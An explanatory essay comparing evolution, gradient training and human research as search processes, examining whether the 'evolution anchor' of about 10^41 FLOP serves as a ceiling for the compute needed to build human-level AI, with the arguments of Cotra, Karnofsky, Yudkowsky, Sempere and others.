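# Comparing the optimisation done by evolution, machine training and human research

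## Three ways of searching for a design

Biological evolution, the training of machine-learning models and human research all produce things that work, such as an eye, a program that transcribes speech and a jet engine. Each process generates candidates, tests them and uses the results to shape the next candidates. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long used one of these processes to predict another, usually starting with the human brain. Biologists can roughly estimate how long evolution took to produce the brain and how many animals were involved, so the size of that effort may help engineers estimate how much effort a machine of equal ability will require.

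A *search process* is any procedure that generates candidate designs and keeps or changes them according to how well they do. Its *design space* is the set of all designs it could in principle produce, and its *objective* is the standard that decides which candidates count as doing well. For example, a thief who works through the combinations of a three-dial bicycle lock in order is running a search. The design space is the 1,000 possible combinations, and the objective is an open lock. Even with the same design space and objective, the number of tries needed depends on the feedback the lock gives. On a good lock, every wrong combination feels the same, so the thief may need all 1,000 tries. On a worn lock, each dial clicks when it reaches its digit, so the thief needs at most 30. With ten dials, the maximum is ten billion tries without the clicks and 100 with them.

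The idea that thinking, evolution and culture are all searches goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1948 report on intelligent machinery. In *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, Sterrett sorts Turing's kinds of search by who or what carries them out. Brains search for combinations with particular properties, natural selection for combinations of genes, and the human community as a whole for new techniques.

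### Once round each loop

Evolution varies genomes, the strings of DNA from which organisms develop. Copying errors (mutations) change a letter here and there, and sexual reproduction shuffles the strings of two parents. Selection occurs because some of the resulting organisms leave more surviving offspring than others. Offspring inherit copies of their parents' genomes, so helpful variants become more common and later mutations modify them. Each life provides little feedback. When a gazelle dies young, nothing records which of its genes was at fault, and whatever it had learned about lions is lost unless another gazelle picked it up by watching.

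Nobody chose evolution's objective. Genomes that leave more copies in their current environment become more common, and selection favours intelligence only when it helps with that, which it often doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a better brain can use more energy and slow an animal's maturation, and that animals in a deadly environment have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection is also driven by contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between immune systems and parasites.

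Gradient-based training, the usual way of making AI systems today, varies numbers. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Suppose its task is to predict the next word of a text. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the word that really came next and computes an error, which is large if the network gave that word a low probability. It then works out, for every weight separately, how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little. Together these slopes make up the *gradient*, which points in the direction that would raise the error fastest, so the program takes a small step the opposite way:

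new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

With a step size of 0.01 and a slope of 0.2, a weight of 0.500 becomes 0.498. The program updates every weight at once, then goes on to the next piece of text.

Machine training normally revises one design, whereas evolution works on a whole population. The process keeps only the weights, so the finished network retains the training text only through the text's effect on them. Researchers chose the objective by writing the error formula and picking the data, although what they ultimately want, such as a useful assistant, may be rather different from accurate next-word prediction. Computers can also run an evolutionary search. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the evolutionary argument is discussed below, treats "artificial evolution", in which programmers breed a population of AIs through variation and selection, as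 a separate route to AI from machine learning.

Human research varies ideas and the things people build from them. A researcher forms a hypothesis, perhaps that a thinner wing will give the same lift for less drag, and rejects most of the alternatives without testing them because theory or experience already rules them out. Experiments test the few that remain. Publication lets people who had no part in the work reuse the result as a component or a starting point. The feedback can include reasons as well as scores. For example, an engineer can look at a broken wing and see where it gave way. Papers, tools and trained colleagues outlast the person who made the discovery. People again choose the objective, and researchers can abandon it halfway for a better one.

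Turing credited the last kind of search to the whole community because, on Sterrett's account, he thought a person spends some twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, then does a little research and adds a very few discoveries to the stock. A single career is therefore a poor measure of what research can find.

The loops are also nested. Evolution built the brains that do research, and researchers design the networks, write the error formulas and run the training. An animal also learns a great deal during its own life. Anyone who compares evolution with training therefore has to decide what corresponds to the animal's learning and to the researcher who designed the network, and much of the later disagreement comes from differences in that choice.

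### Counting the work

The usual unit of computation in these comparisons is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A person who did one sum a second without stopping would do about 30 million in a year. A laptop that does a trillion a second would do 3.6 × 10^15 in an hour. That is about eight *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, more than the person does in a year.

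FLOP per second (which many writers shorten, confusingly, to FLOPS) measures how fast a machine runs. Total FLOP measures how much computation a whole process used, whether that process is one training run or the entire history of animal nervous systems. Neurons do not literally do arithmetic, so a FLOP figure for a brain is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same job. The estimate depends on how much of the neuron's detail the estimator thinks the job requires, which is one reason people count in orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom's range for simulating the neurons of evolutionary history within a year spans thirteen orders of magnitude.

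FLOP measures what a search spends. How good its result is needs some other measure, and a few writers have proposed one in bits.

### Four conclusions that are easy to run together

Once one search has succeeded, people draw at least four different conclusions about the next one, and they often slide between them without noticing.

The most modest conclusion is that a design exists, and one example is enough to establish this, however wasteful or lucky the search that found it. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) observes that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aeroplane, and argues that animal brains do the same for intelligence.

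An *upper bound on effort* is a stronger claim, that a new search needs no more effort than the old one did. This holds only if the new searchers can repeat the old search or improve on it, and if the old search did not succeed through a fluke that would take a thousand planets to repeat. Even then, the bound is usually soft, which means the true requirement is probably, but not certainly, below it.

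Treating evolution's figure as an estimate of the *likely effort* is a stronger claim than treating it as an upper bound, because it implies that the true figure is close to evolution's, not just below it. Flight shows how far apart the two can be. Evolution took many millions of years to produce wings, while engineers, as Moravec notes, far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of their first successes. Evolution's timetable was a correct upper bound, but it would have been almost no help in predicting when the aeroplane would arrive.

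The last conclusion is that a new design may share some features of the evolved one and differ in others, largely regardless of how much effort the search takes. Aeroplanes have wings but don't flap them. Moravec gives the example of the octopus and its relatives, whose large brains and imaging eyes evolved separately from those of vertebrates. Their optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so they have no blind spot, and their brain forms a ring around the gullet. A forecaster who knew only vertebrates could have predicted the imaging eye but missed the ring-shaped brain. The method of producing a design may differ too. Shulman and Bostrom stress that the evolution of human intelligence shows that variation and selection is one way to produce it, which leaves open whether it is the only way or the easiest.

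### Where the question came from

Turing drew the parallel with evolution in 1950. He imagined an experimenter who tries one learning machine after another, with the experimenter's judgement playing the part of natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. Sterrett qualifies the parallel by pointing out that the experimenter picks machines for their ability to learn, whereas natural selection picks organisms for survival value.

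In 1976 Moravec used the parallel between genetic and cultural evolution to argue that if evolution managed to build something, designing its equal cannot be impossibly hard. Cultural evolution has methods that genetic evolution lacks, he wrote, but "the overall process is essentially the same": try many possibilities, select the best, and combine successes from different lines. In both, the number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts. The way round this is to build in stages, from proteins to cells to organs, so that the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage. The argument is neat, but it relies heavily on the two processes being "essentially the same". Someone who thinks that selection can cross parts of design space that engineers cannot, or the reverse, has no reason to accept it.

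Moravec also tried to quantify the gap between brains and machines. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel picture that arrives ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on such a picture, so he took it to perform 1,000 operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for each operation. Human vision was therefore ahead by a factor of 1.6 million, which Moravec reduced to roughly 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

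The better-known version appeared in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began with the retina, whose edge and motion detection he put at a billion operations a second, and scaled up by the number of neurons to get ten trillion (10^13) for the whole brain. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay, he described the same figure as ten thousand times the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the day. For a later book he scaled by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold to 10^14.

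All these figures are for running a brain, and leave out the work evolution did to find its design. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought speed was the wrong thing to count, because existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theory. He joked that the theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the evolutionary argument compactly. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long. There will therefore be AI unless disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention intervenes. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Evolution works without prior intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the job much faster. Chalmers allowed that an opponent might attribute evolution's success to enormous luck, or to a history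 too complex for anyone to duplicate. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and he considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware. The argument supports the claims that a design exists and that finding it is feasible, but it includes no estimate of the effort required.

Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in the second premise. Even if intelligence was not very hard for evolution to reach, concluding that it is not extremely hard for engineers requires some optimism about engineers, and the evidence for that optimism has to come from somewhere other than evolution. With enough optimism, evolution becomes irrelevant to the argument, since clever people might solve even problems that blind search could not. They therefore treat separately a second argument, in which engineers rerun selection itself on fast enough computers. That argument depends on how much computation the rerun would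 take and whether evolution's success on Earth was a lucky accident.

There are now three main positions on comparing evolution with AI development. Some forecasters treat the computation used by evolution as an upper bound, so they think human-level AI probably needs less than the evolution anchor, an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems did in the course of human evolution. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, reject the comparison. In the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the computing power needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders know, in a way that almost nobody can specify. A third group accepts the comparison only if evolution is matched with whatever process designs a learner, and the training of a model with the learning that one animal does in its lifetime.

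## The case that evolution's cost sets a ceiling

To use evolution as a ceiling, a forecaster needs an estimate of the computation used in the search that produced the brain, which Moravec's figures left out. The estimate people usually cite comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. A transformative AI is one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though people who use the report mostly treat it as roughly human-level AI. The report starts from six biological quantities, which it calls anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, and the smallest is the *lifetime anchor*, an estimate of the computation that one human brain does while growing up.

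### From worms to 10^41

The evolution anchor is the number of animals alive at a typical moment, times the computation each nervous system does per second, times the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared.

For the number of animals, Cotra used nematodes, tiny worms that live almost everywhere in enormous numbers. Estimates of how many are alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. She credited each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second, which is roughly one operation per synapse per second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is some 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. The result is:

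10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Worms are a better basis than humans for Cotra's average, because tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now, whereas there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. Cotra did also consider humans. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25. She wrote that she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly, and her probability distribution extends many orders of magnitude to either side of 10^41.

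One of two larger figures in circulation, 10^43, comes from Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, in which a character has supposedly calculated how much computation it took for brains to evolve. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review of the dispute, both repeat the figure when they discuss the dialogue, so it's easy to mistake it for Cotra's.

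The 10^45 figure comes from a separate calculation by Ege Erdil, who estimated how much computation the Earth's energy could have supported. Cotra had instead estimated how much computation nervous systems performed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, sets out Erdil's steps. He started from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's limit is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. At that limit, and at 3 kelvin, the budget would be enough for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then took off two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP needs many erasures, four or five because real systems run well above the limit, two or three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and two because the Earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. This leaves about 10^36 FLOP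 a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The largest reductions would give a total of 10^43, and the smallest 10^46.

Cotra calculated the lifetime anchor by assuming that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and that the brain does 10^15 FLOP per second throughout. That gives 10^24 FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. By these estimates, the world's worms together do that much computation every tenth of a second.

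Cotra didn't think 10^24 FLOP, roughly the computation in a human upbringing, would be enough. Babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a readiness to see faces or pick up grammar. The language models of 2020 also needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on text that would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. So she centred the lifetime estimate about a thousand times higher, near 10^27 FLOP, and still gave it only a 5% chance of being the right guide. Training runs have since passed the unadjusted figure. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI computation, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times as much.

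### Imitation as the worst case

The argument for a ceiling has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution found a design for human-level intelligence, without foresight, at a cost of about 10^41 FLOP.
2. Researchers with that much computation could at worst imitate evolution by rerunning selection on their computers.
3. So researchers should need no more than about 10^41 FLOP.

Nobody has to carry out the imitation for the argument to work. It is a fallback, there to show that a researcher with no better idea would still have something to try, and any better idea can only lower the cost. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, considers the figure relevant for this reason: he thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. (Yudkowsky, in the dialogue, calls it irrelevant.)

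There are also reasons to think evolution used more computation than necessary to produce intelligence. Cotra points out that the number of animals alive at once depends on how many the habitat can feed, not on how many a search for intelligence would need. The number was probably far larger than such a search required. Fitness is also a noisy signal of intelligence, because survival and reproduction depend on many other things, including chance events such as floods. An experimenter could test directly for the abilities that matter.

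Her other evidence comes from AI. Machines can now recognise objects and control movement, two abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, after far less computation than evolution took to produce them. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP in training. The animals in her sum do that much in well under a second, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar ought to be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. StarCraft programs and jellyfish are good at such different things that I wouldn't put an exact figure on how much more efficient training is, but it's hard to dispute that it is more efficient.

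The same evidence makes 10^41 safer as a ceiling but less useful as an estimate of the compute likely to be needed. Ahuja and Schmidt find the figure hard to take seriously because GPT-4's training corresponds to a second or two of worm activity, yet GPT-4 can do much more than a worm.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reprints, reached the same ceiling without an argument about rerunning evolution. In her model, researchers always find roughly the best algorithm for the computing power they have. They will therefore match biology once they have as much computing power as it used, or sooner if biology's algorithm was not the best for that amount. Kosoy found part of the model suspicious, because it requires a smooth relation between computation and performance to hold across very different algorithms.

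Cotra put the chance that the true requirement exceeds the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP at about 10%. She thought 25% was defensible and could not see how anyone would defend 50%. She separately gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight as the best guide to the requirement, which is the chance that the requirement lies near the anchor.

### Bounding and pinpointing

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky explains how he thinks a forecaster can use a number that almost certainly overstates the cost. He contrasts Cotra's method with a climate model. Climate modellers try to estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, so that they can make a best guess at a particular temperature. Karnofsky calls this pinpointing. Cotra's method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of assembling training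 data or a breakthrough in algorithms. It also treats AI as the product of one enormous run of trial and error, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build it that way.

Karnofsky argues that the method can *bound* the answer by showing which forecasts would be surprising. On Cotra's projections of prices and spending, by 2100 a project could afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed, so he would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He puts the chance that it will at about two in three, could sympathise with anyone who said one in three or 80 to 90%, and has trouble understanding forecasts outside that range. This is a very soft bound. If he were sure of the ceiling, and sure that computation was the only obstacle, his estimate would have to be close to 100%. He leaves the remaining third for other obstacles, and because he thinks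 people who predict something so dramatic carry a burden of proof.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concedes that the Bio Anchors report's central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, because most forecasts are now earlier. This counts against the report as an estimate of the arrival date, but not as a ceiling, which allows for earlier arrival.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, also uses the anchor as a loose upper bound, and he doesn't expect anyone ever to reach it. He is interested in how it affects the probabilities of lower compute requirements. Someone who believes that performing evolution's worth of computation, however many years it took, would have a 90% chance of working has accepted a 90% chance that the requirement is 10^41 FLOP or less. Past training runs have largely ruled out the bottom of the range, so that 90% must lie between the largest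 of those runs and the ceiling.

A forecast with made-up probabilities shows the effect. AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019, used 10^23 FLOP, eighteen orders of magnitude below the ceiling. If a forecaster spreads the 90% evenly over those eighteen orders, each gets 5%, and there is a 30% chance that the requirement is below 10^29 FLOP, a trillionth of the ceiling. Someone who started out thinking the requirement might as easily be 10^80 FLOP would have put far less probability below 10^29.

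The chance of a requirement below 10^29 depends heavily on spreading the 90% evenly. A forecaster who thought evolution was close to the most compute-efficient search possible would put most of the 90% just under 10^41, leaving almost no chance below 10^29. The ceiling alone doesn't rule this out, but Cotra's reasons for thinking that evolution was wasteful count against it, as does the progress AI has made with little compute. Kokotajlo thinks people should stop concentrating probability around the anchor.

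### The world the worms lived in

The 10^41 figure counts only the computation done by brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that nobody could rerun evolution by simulating neurons alone. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so the simulation also needs an environment. His example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose training required simulating the board as well as running the network. A Go board takes almost no computation to simulate, but a planet with weather, prey and parasites might take more than all the brains on it. Sempere accepts that a true rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, which is why the omission bothers him. He could not say how big the error was, only that it might be many orders of magnitude.

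Cotra's report discusses the problem in a later part. All six anchors assume that running the model takes far more compute than running whatever it trains on. This is clearly true of a model that learns from text. For programs that play video games, the two amounts are similar, and Cotra expected the model's share to grow as models got larger. Some people who replied to Sempere added that a training run on evolution's scale might consist of fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time against copies of the same program. That may well be a good way to build an AI, but it is no longer a rerun of evolution, and evolution's success is no evidence that simple games are enough.

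Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the compute needed to simulate two worlds that Sempere had mentioned. The recommended hardware for Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a machine that simulates the Earth's atmosphere can do about 4 × 10^13. Over 10^16 seconds, they would do 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals are less than a billionth of the evolution anchor, so the objection would disappear if one such world were enough. It probably isn't, because the Minecraft figure is for one player's computer and an atmosphere model has no animals in it.

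Kokotajlo argued that since the brains already need 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that addition is nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for every square of ten metres by ten, or about one high-end graphics card each. He thought this was probably enough for a very detailed physical simulation. Sempere was less sure, because animals and weather cross from one square to the next, and a program that saves computation on empty regions still has to keep the whole world consistent.

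Divided among 10^21 nematodes, the same amount of compute gives each worm a few thousand FLOP per second to simulate its entire surroundings. Kokotajlo reckoned that giving each worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude, bringing the total to around 10^48 FLOP. He doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred to use the compute on human-sized creatures. But the worms account for nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP. If they can be left out of the simulated world because they contributed little to the evolution of intelligence, it's hard to see why the estimate should include their neurons.

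*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, questions whether an estimate of evolution's computation should single out neurons. Doing so makes sense for the lifetime anchor, because a child's brain is what improves, and its own activity improves it. In evolution the DNA improves, and a worm's thoughts affect that only by helping the worm survive and breed, as its gut does. The post therefore counts everything that decided which animals reproduced, and estimates the computation needed to simulate it atom by atom: 10^28 atoms in a person, times 10^10 people, times 10^6 for other life and the environment, times 10^16 seconds, at one FLOP per atom per second. The post gives the total as 10^70, but the factors multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt noticed. One FLOP per atom per second is also much too low, since every atom responds continuously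 to its neighbours. The blogger doesn't expect anyone to need that much computation, because researchers can learn from working brains.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, but gave up. They worked part-time for two months in 2023 and later posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum as an unpolished draft. They spent about fifteen hours on how crude a world could be and still produce intelligence, including how large it would have to be and whether it would need microbes or real weather. They found no principled place to stop simplifying, and they came to suspect that simplifying defeated the purpose of the anchor. The anchor was attractive because it was based on what evolution actually took, and a simpler world would replace that with their guess about what it might have taken.

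Published criticisms would change the figure by very different amounts. Sempere's two example worlds leave it at 10^41, the atom-by-atom simulation raises it to 10^60, and allowing for luck in evolution's success adds between zero and six orders of magnitude. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, argued that a rerun of evolution needs bodies to connect brains to the world, and a space of possible brain designs at least as rich as the one evolution explored. Both would increase the computation required, by amounts nobody has estimated.

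Ahuja and Schmidt also revised Erdil's energy calculation, replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain. They got ceilings of about 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The agreement is weak independent confirmation because it depends on the size of a further discount. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. To get their totals, they must have divided by a further few million, presumably to exclude energy that wasn't used for computation. The method also doesn't resolve Sempere's objection. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process did, so the Earth's energy budget might not cover a simulation of the Earth.

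### What is left of the ceiling

How much the environment matters depends on how the forecaster uses the ceiling. Kokotajlo's use of it holds up fairly well. The table repeats the made-up example above for each of the larger totals, with 90% of the probability spread evenly between 10^23 FLOP and the ceiling.

| What the total covers | Ceiling (FLOP) | Chance that 10^29 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
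| Nervous systems only | 10^41 | 30% |
| What the Earth's energy could have computed | 10^45 | 25% |
| Nervous systems, plus a graphics card for every worm | 10^48 | 22% |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10^60 | 15% |

Raising the ceiling by nineteen orders of magnitude only halves the chance, because the probability is spread over orders of magnitude rather than over FLOP. Doubt about whether the rerun would work at all can lower the chance as much as a higher ceiling would. If the ceiling stays at 10^41 but there is only a 75% chance that the requirement lies below it, the figure falls to 25%, the same as if the ceiling had moved to 10^45.

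Karnofsky's use of the ceiling is more fragile, because he needs that much computation to become affordable by 2100. In Cotra's projections, it barely does. Those projections also assume that better methods will reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution by as much as five orders of magnitude, at a rate based on progress in machine learning. The computation needed to simulate weather and soil may not fall as quickly. If simulating the worms' surroundings added another seven orders of magnitude, the rerun would be unaffordable this century. Karnofsky could still argue from the anchors that require less computation, but he could no longer guarantee that rerunning evolution would be an option if everything else failed.

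A defender can keep the ceiling low by arguing that most of the Earth was irrelevant to the evolution of intelligence, and that simulating a few islands with reasonably accurate physics and capable predators would be enough. This is quite plausible, but the original argument assumed a researcher who could copy evolution without understanding how to design a mind. To decide what to leave out, that researcher would have to know which parts of the world made animals intelligent.

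## The case that the processes cannot be compared

How much computation a search needs depends on what the searcher already knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued about AI forecasts since the 1990s, thinks this is enough to make the computation evolution used useless as a guide to how much AI will need. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imagined conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, with an anonymous person on the internet in 2006 who puts evolution's total at 10^43 operations, and with Open Philanthropy in 2020. Yudkowsky wrote nearly all the lines himself, so the strength of his opponents' arguments depends on how well he presented them. Real opponents replied afterwards, and some of the most useful exchanges are in the comments.

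Yudkowsky makes four complaints. First, evolution and AI development use computation in different ways. Second, people who understand neither process have no reason to expect both to need the same amount. Third, the computation AI requires depends on what researchers know, and nobody can work out from biology how their knowledge affects it. Fourth, the figure based on evolution is predictably too high. The last complaint fits awkwardly with the other three, as he noticed while writing.

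### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks that forecasting human-level AI from the amount of computation the brain uses is as bad as forecasting it from the brain's power consumption. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If two systems that do the same job had to use similar amounts of a resource, it shouldn't matter which resource the forecaster picked.

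He thinks people see that the comparison is absurd for watts because they know how brains and computers use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions back across their membranes after each signal, and chips use it to switch transistors. In his view, comparing computation looks reasonable only because people can't see the differences. Hardly anyone knows how the brain uses its computation, and in 2021 nobody knew how the first human-level AI would use its own.

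In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if certain conditions held. Machines would have to get systematically better as they used more power, not counting waste. They would have to have shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's consumption, and to be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption only now, just as they begin to succeed at tasks such as vision. There would also have to be no better measure available. Computation roughly meets these conditions, but power doesn't, because extra power is mainly used to run extra computation.

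This seems right within limits. Drawing a hundred times the brain's power doesn't make an electric kettle intelligent, whereas neural networks generally do better with more computation. People can check whether a resource is a fair basis for comparison, and a bad choice of resource doesn't discredit all the others.

A more important difference between watts and FLOP for the ceiling is that a brain's FLOP figure is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's job, while its power use is not. If the FLOP estimate is correct, a computer that can do that many operations can do the job. But engineers can't yet build hardware as energy-efficient as neurons. A single high-end graphics card draws several hundred watts, so a forecaster who took the brain's 20 watts as the most that human-level AI could need would probably be wrong. Karnofsky similarly says there is more reason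 to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation, which is a matter of software, than its use of power. The evolution anchor is a sum of brain FLOP figures, so the same reasoning applies to it, but only for the neurons and not for the environment.

The wattage argument therefore counts against the assumption that AI will use *about* as much computation as biology did simply because both produce intelligence, but it does little to refute the claim that AI will need *no more*.

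### An unknown key and an unknown lock

Yudkowsky next argues that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", meaning that a forecaster who knows neither how evolution used its computation nor how AI developers will use theirs can't make up for one gap with the other.

The amount of search evolution needed is evidence about how much developing AI will need only if some common constraint applies to both. One suitcase's weight is a decent guide to the weight of the next on the belt because the same airline limit applies to both, but it is no guide to the load of a lorry. For evolution and AI research, the obvious candidate for a common constraint is the difficulty of the task. If intelligence is so hard to find that any search must go through an enormous number of trials, both will need them. But the forecaster was hoping to learn from evolution whether intelligence is that hard to find,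 and so can't assume that it is to justify the comparison.

Yudkowsky adds that people can predict how they would react to learning exactly how brains and future AIs use computation. He thinks they would find the two so different that they would stop comparing them, so they may as well stop now. Learning the details did have that effect for energy, but for computation he is guessing about details that nobody has seen. He concedes that he has had little success persuading people with this argument.

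Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment, restated the objection in a comment on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He pictured evolution and human research as two paths through one space of possible solutions. People can have insights and build on them, which evolution can't do, so their path may be quite different and may lead to a different region. He argued that anyone who uses one path to predict the other must show that the two have enough in common. Shimi thought Karnofsky had simply assumed the point in dispute, that research would follow the same path as evolution or a faster one to the same place.

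Karnofsky answered that evolution played only a minor part in Cotra's report, mainly as an upper bound. He didn't see why a great difference between two processes undermined the guess that the second would require no more computation than the first. Shimi had already accepted that the cost of simulating evolution, with every detail that mattered, would be an upper bound on the effort research needed, and he thought Yudkowsky would agree. But he objected that the number was so large, and the necessary level of detail so uncertain, that it was useless for predicting dates.

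Treating the computation evolution used as an estimate of what researchers will need requires the two paths to be correlated, while treating it as an upper bound requires only a guarantee that researchers could go back and follow evolution's path if their own led nowhere. Separate paths could still threaten the upper bound if evolution can discover kinds of algorithm that people can't. Kosoy's argument for the bound, which doesn't involve rerunning evolution, assumes that it can't, a condition she added in a footnote in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If that assumption is wrong, her argument fails, and the bound depends entirely on researchers' ability to rerun selection.

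### The photocopied novel

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, thought Shimi had the burden of proof backwards. Even a rerun of evolution from slightly different starting conditions would take a different path, so the existence of two paths proves little. Researchers, unlike evolution, can also look at what the other process produced. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer the brain, and Cannell cited the AI company DeepMind as an explicit example. Such copying would supply the connection that Yudkowsky says is missing.

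Shimi replied that DeepMind's way of borrowing from the brain depends heavily on human insight and looks nothing like natural selection. Cannell granted that the paths differ but argued that if one search fully reverse-engineers what another found, both end with the same result. The brain's efficiency would then be relevant to AI however researchers got there.

Both of them have a point, because they are talking about different uses of computation. If researchers copy the brain, the computation needed to *run* a brain becomes a reasonable guide to the computation needed to run the AI. The computation evolution used in its search still isn't a reasonable guide to how much the researchers' search will need, just as the years a novelist spent writing a book don't tell you how long it will take to photocopy. Successful copying would let the researchers search with far less computation than evolution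 used, which supports the evolution figure as a ceiling but counts against it as an estimate.

Cannell's argument also depends on the word "fully". An engineer who borrows one idea from the brain, such as layers of simple units, and gets the rest from mathematics and trial and error may build something very different from the brain.

A forecaster who wants to use evolution's computation as an estimate would have to meet Shimi's burden in some other way. One participant described what this might involve in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a thread Yudkowsky began in December 2025. The participant defended Cotra's approach, but only as less bad than every other method of forecasting AI. Cotra's use of the brain relied partly on the idea that the gap between natural and man-made things is about the same in different fields. The participant thought the support for this idea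 was small and fragile. To believe it, they would want a rule for choosing the measurements, many more examples, a check that the gap was equally regular in, say, 1950 and 2000, and some theory of why it should be regular. Nobody in the exchange claimed to have done that work.

### The function nobody has measured

Yudkowsky's third argument has the most force, and it would still apply if the other three failed. He thinks the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things. One is the amount of computing power people can get hold of, which has risen steadily enough to plot on a graph. Another is how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to plot. The last is a function, which we can call C, that gives the computation needed to build human-level AI at each level of knowledge. AI becomes possible when:

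computation available ≥ C(what researchers know)

Almost nobody knows anything about C. Yudkowsky compares this to his joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum.

A made-up example shows how much depends on C. Suppose biology has fixed one value of C, so that researchers who know nothing useful would need 10^41 FLOP. Suppose also that a project can afford 10^24 FLOP today, and that this amount grows tenfold every two years.

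| What researchers learn | Years until AI is affordable |
|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 34 |
| Enough to cut the requirement tenfold every two years | 17 |
| One discovery this year that cuts it by a factor of 10^10, then nothing | 14 |

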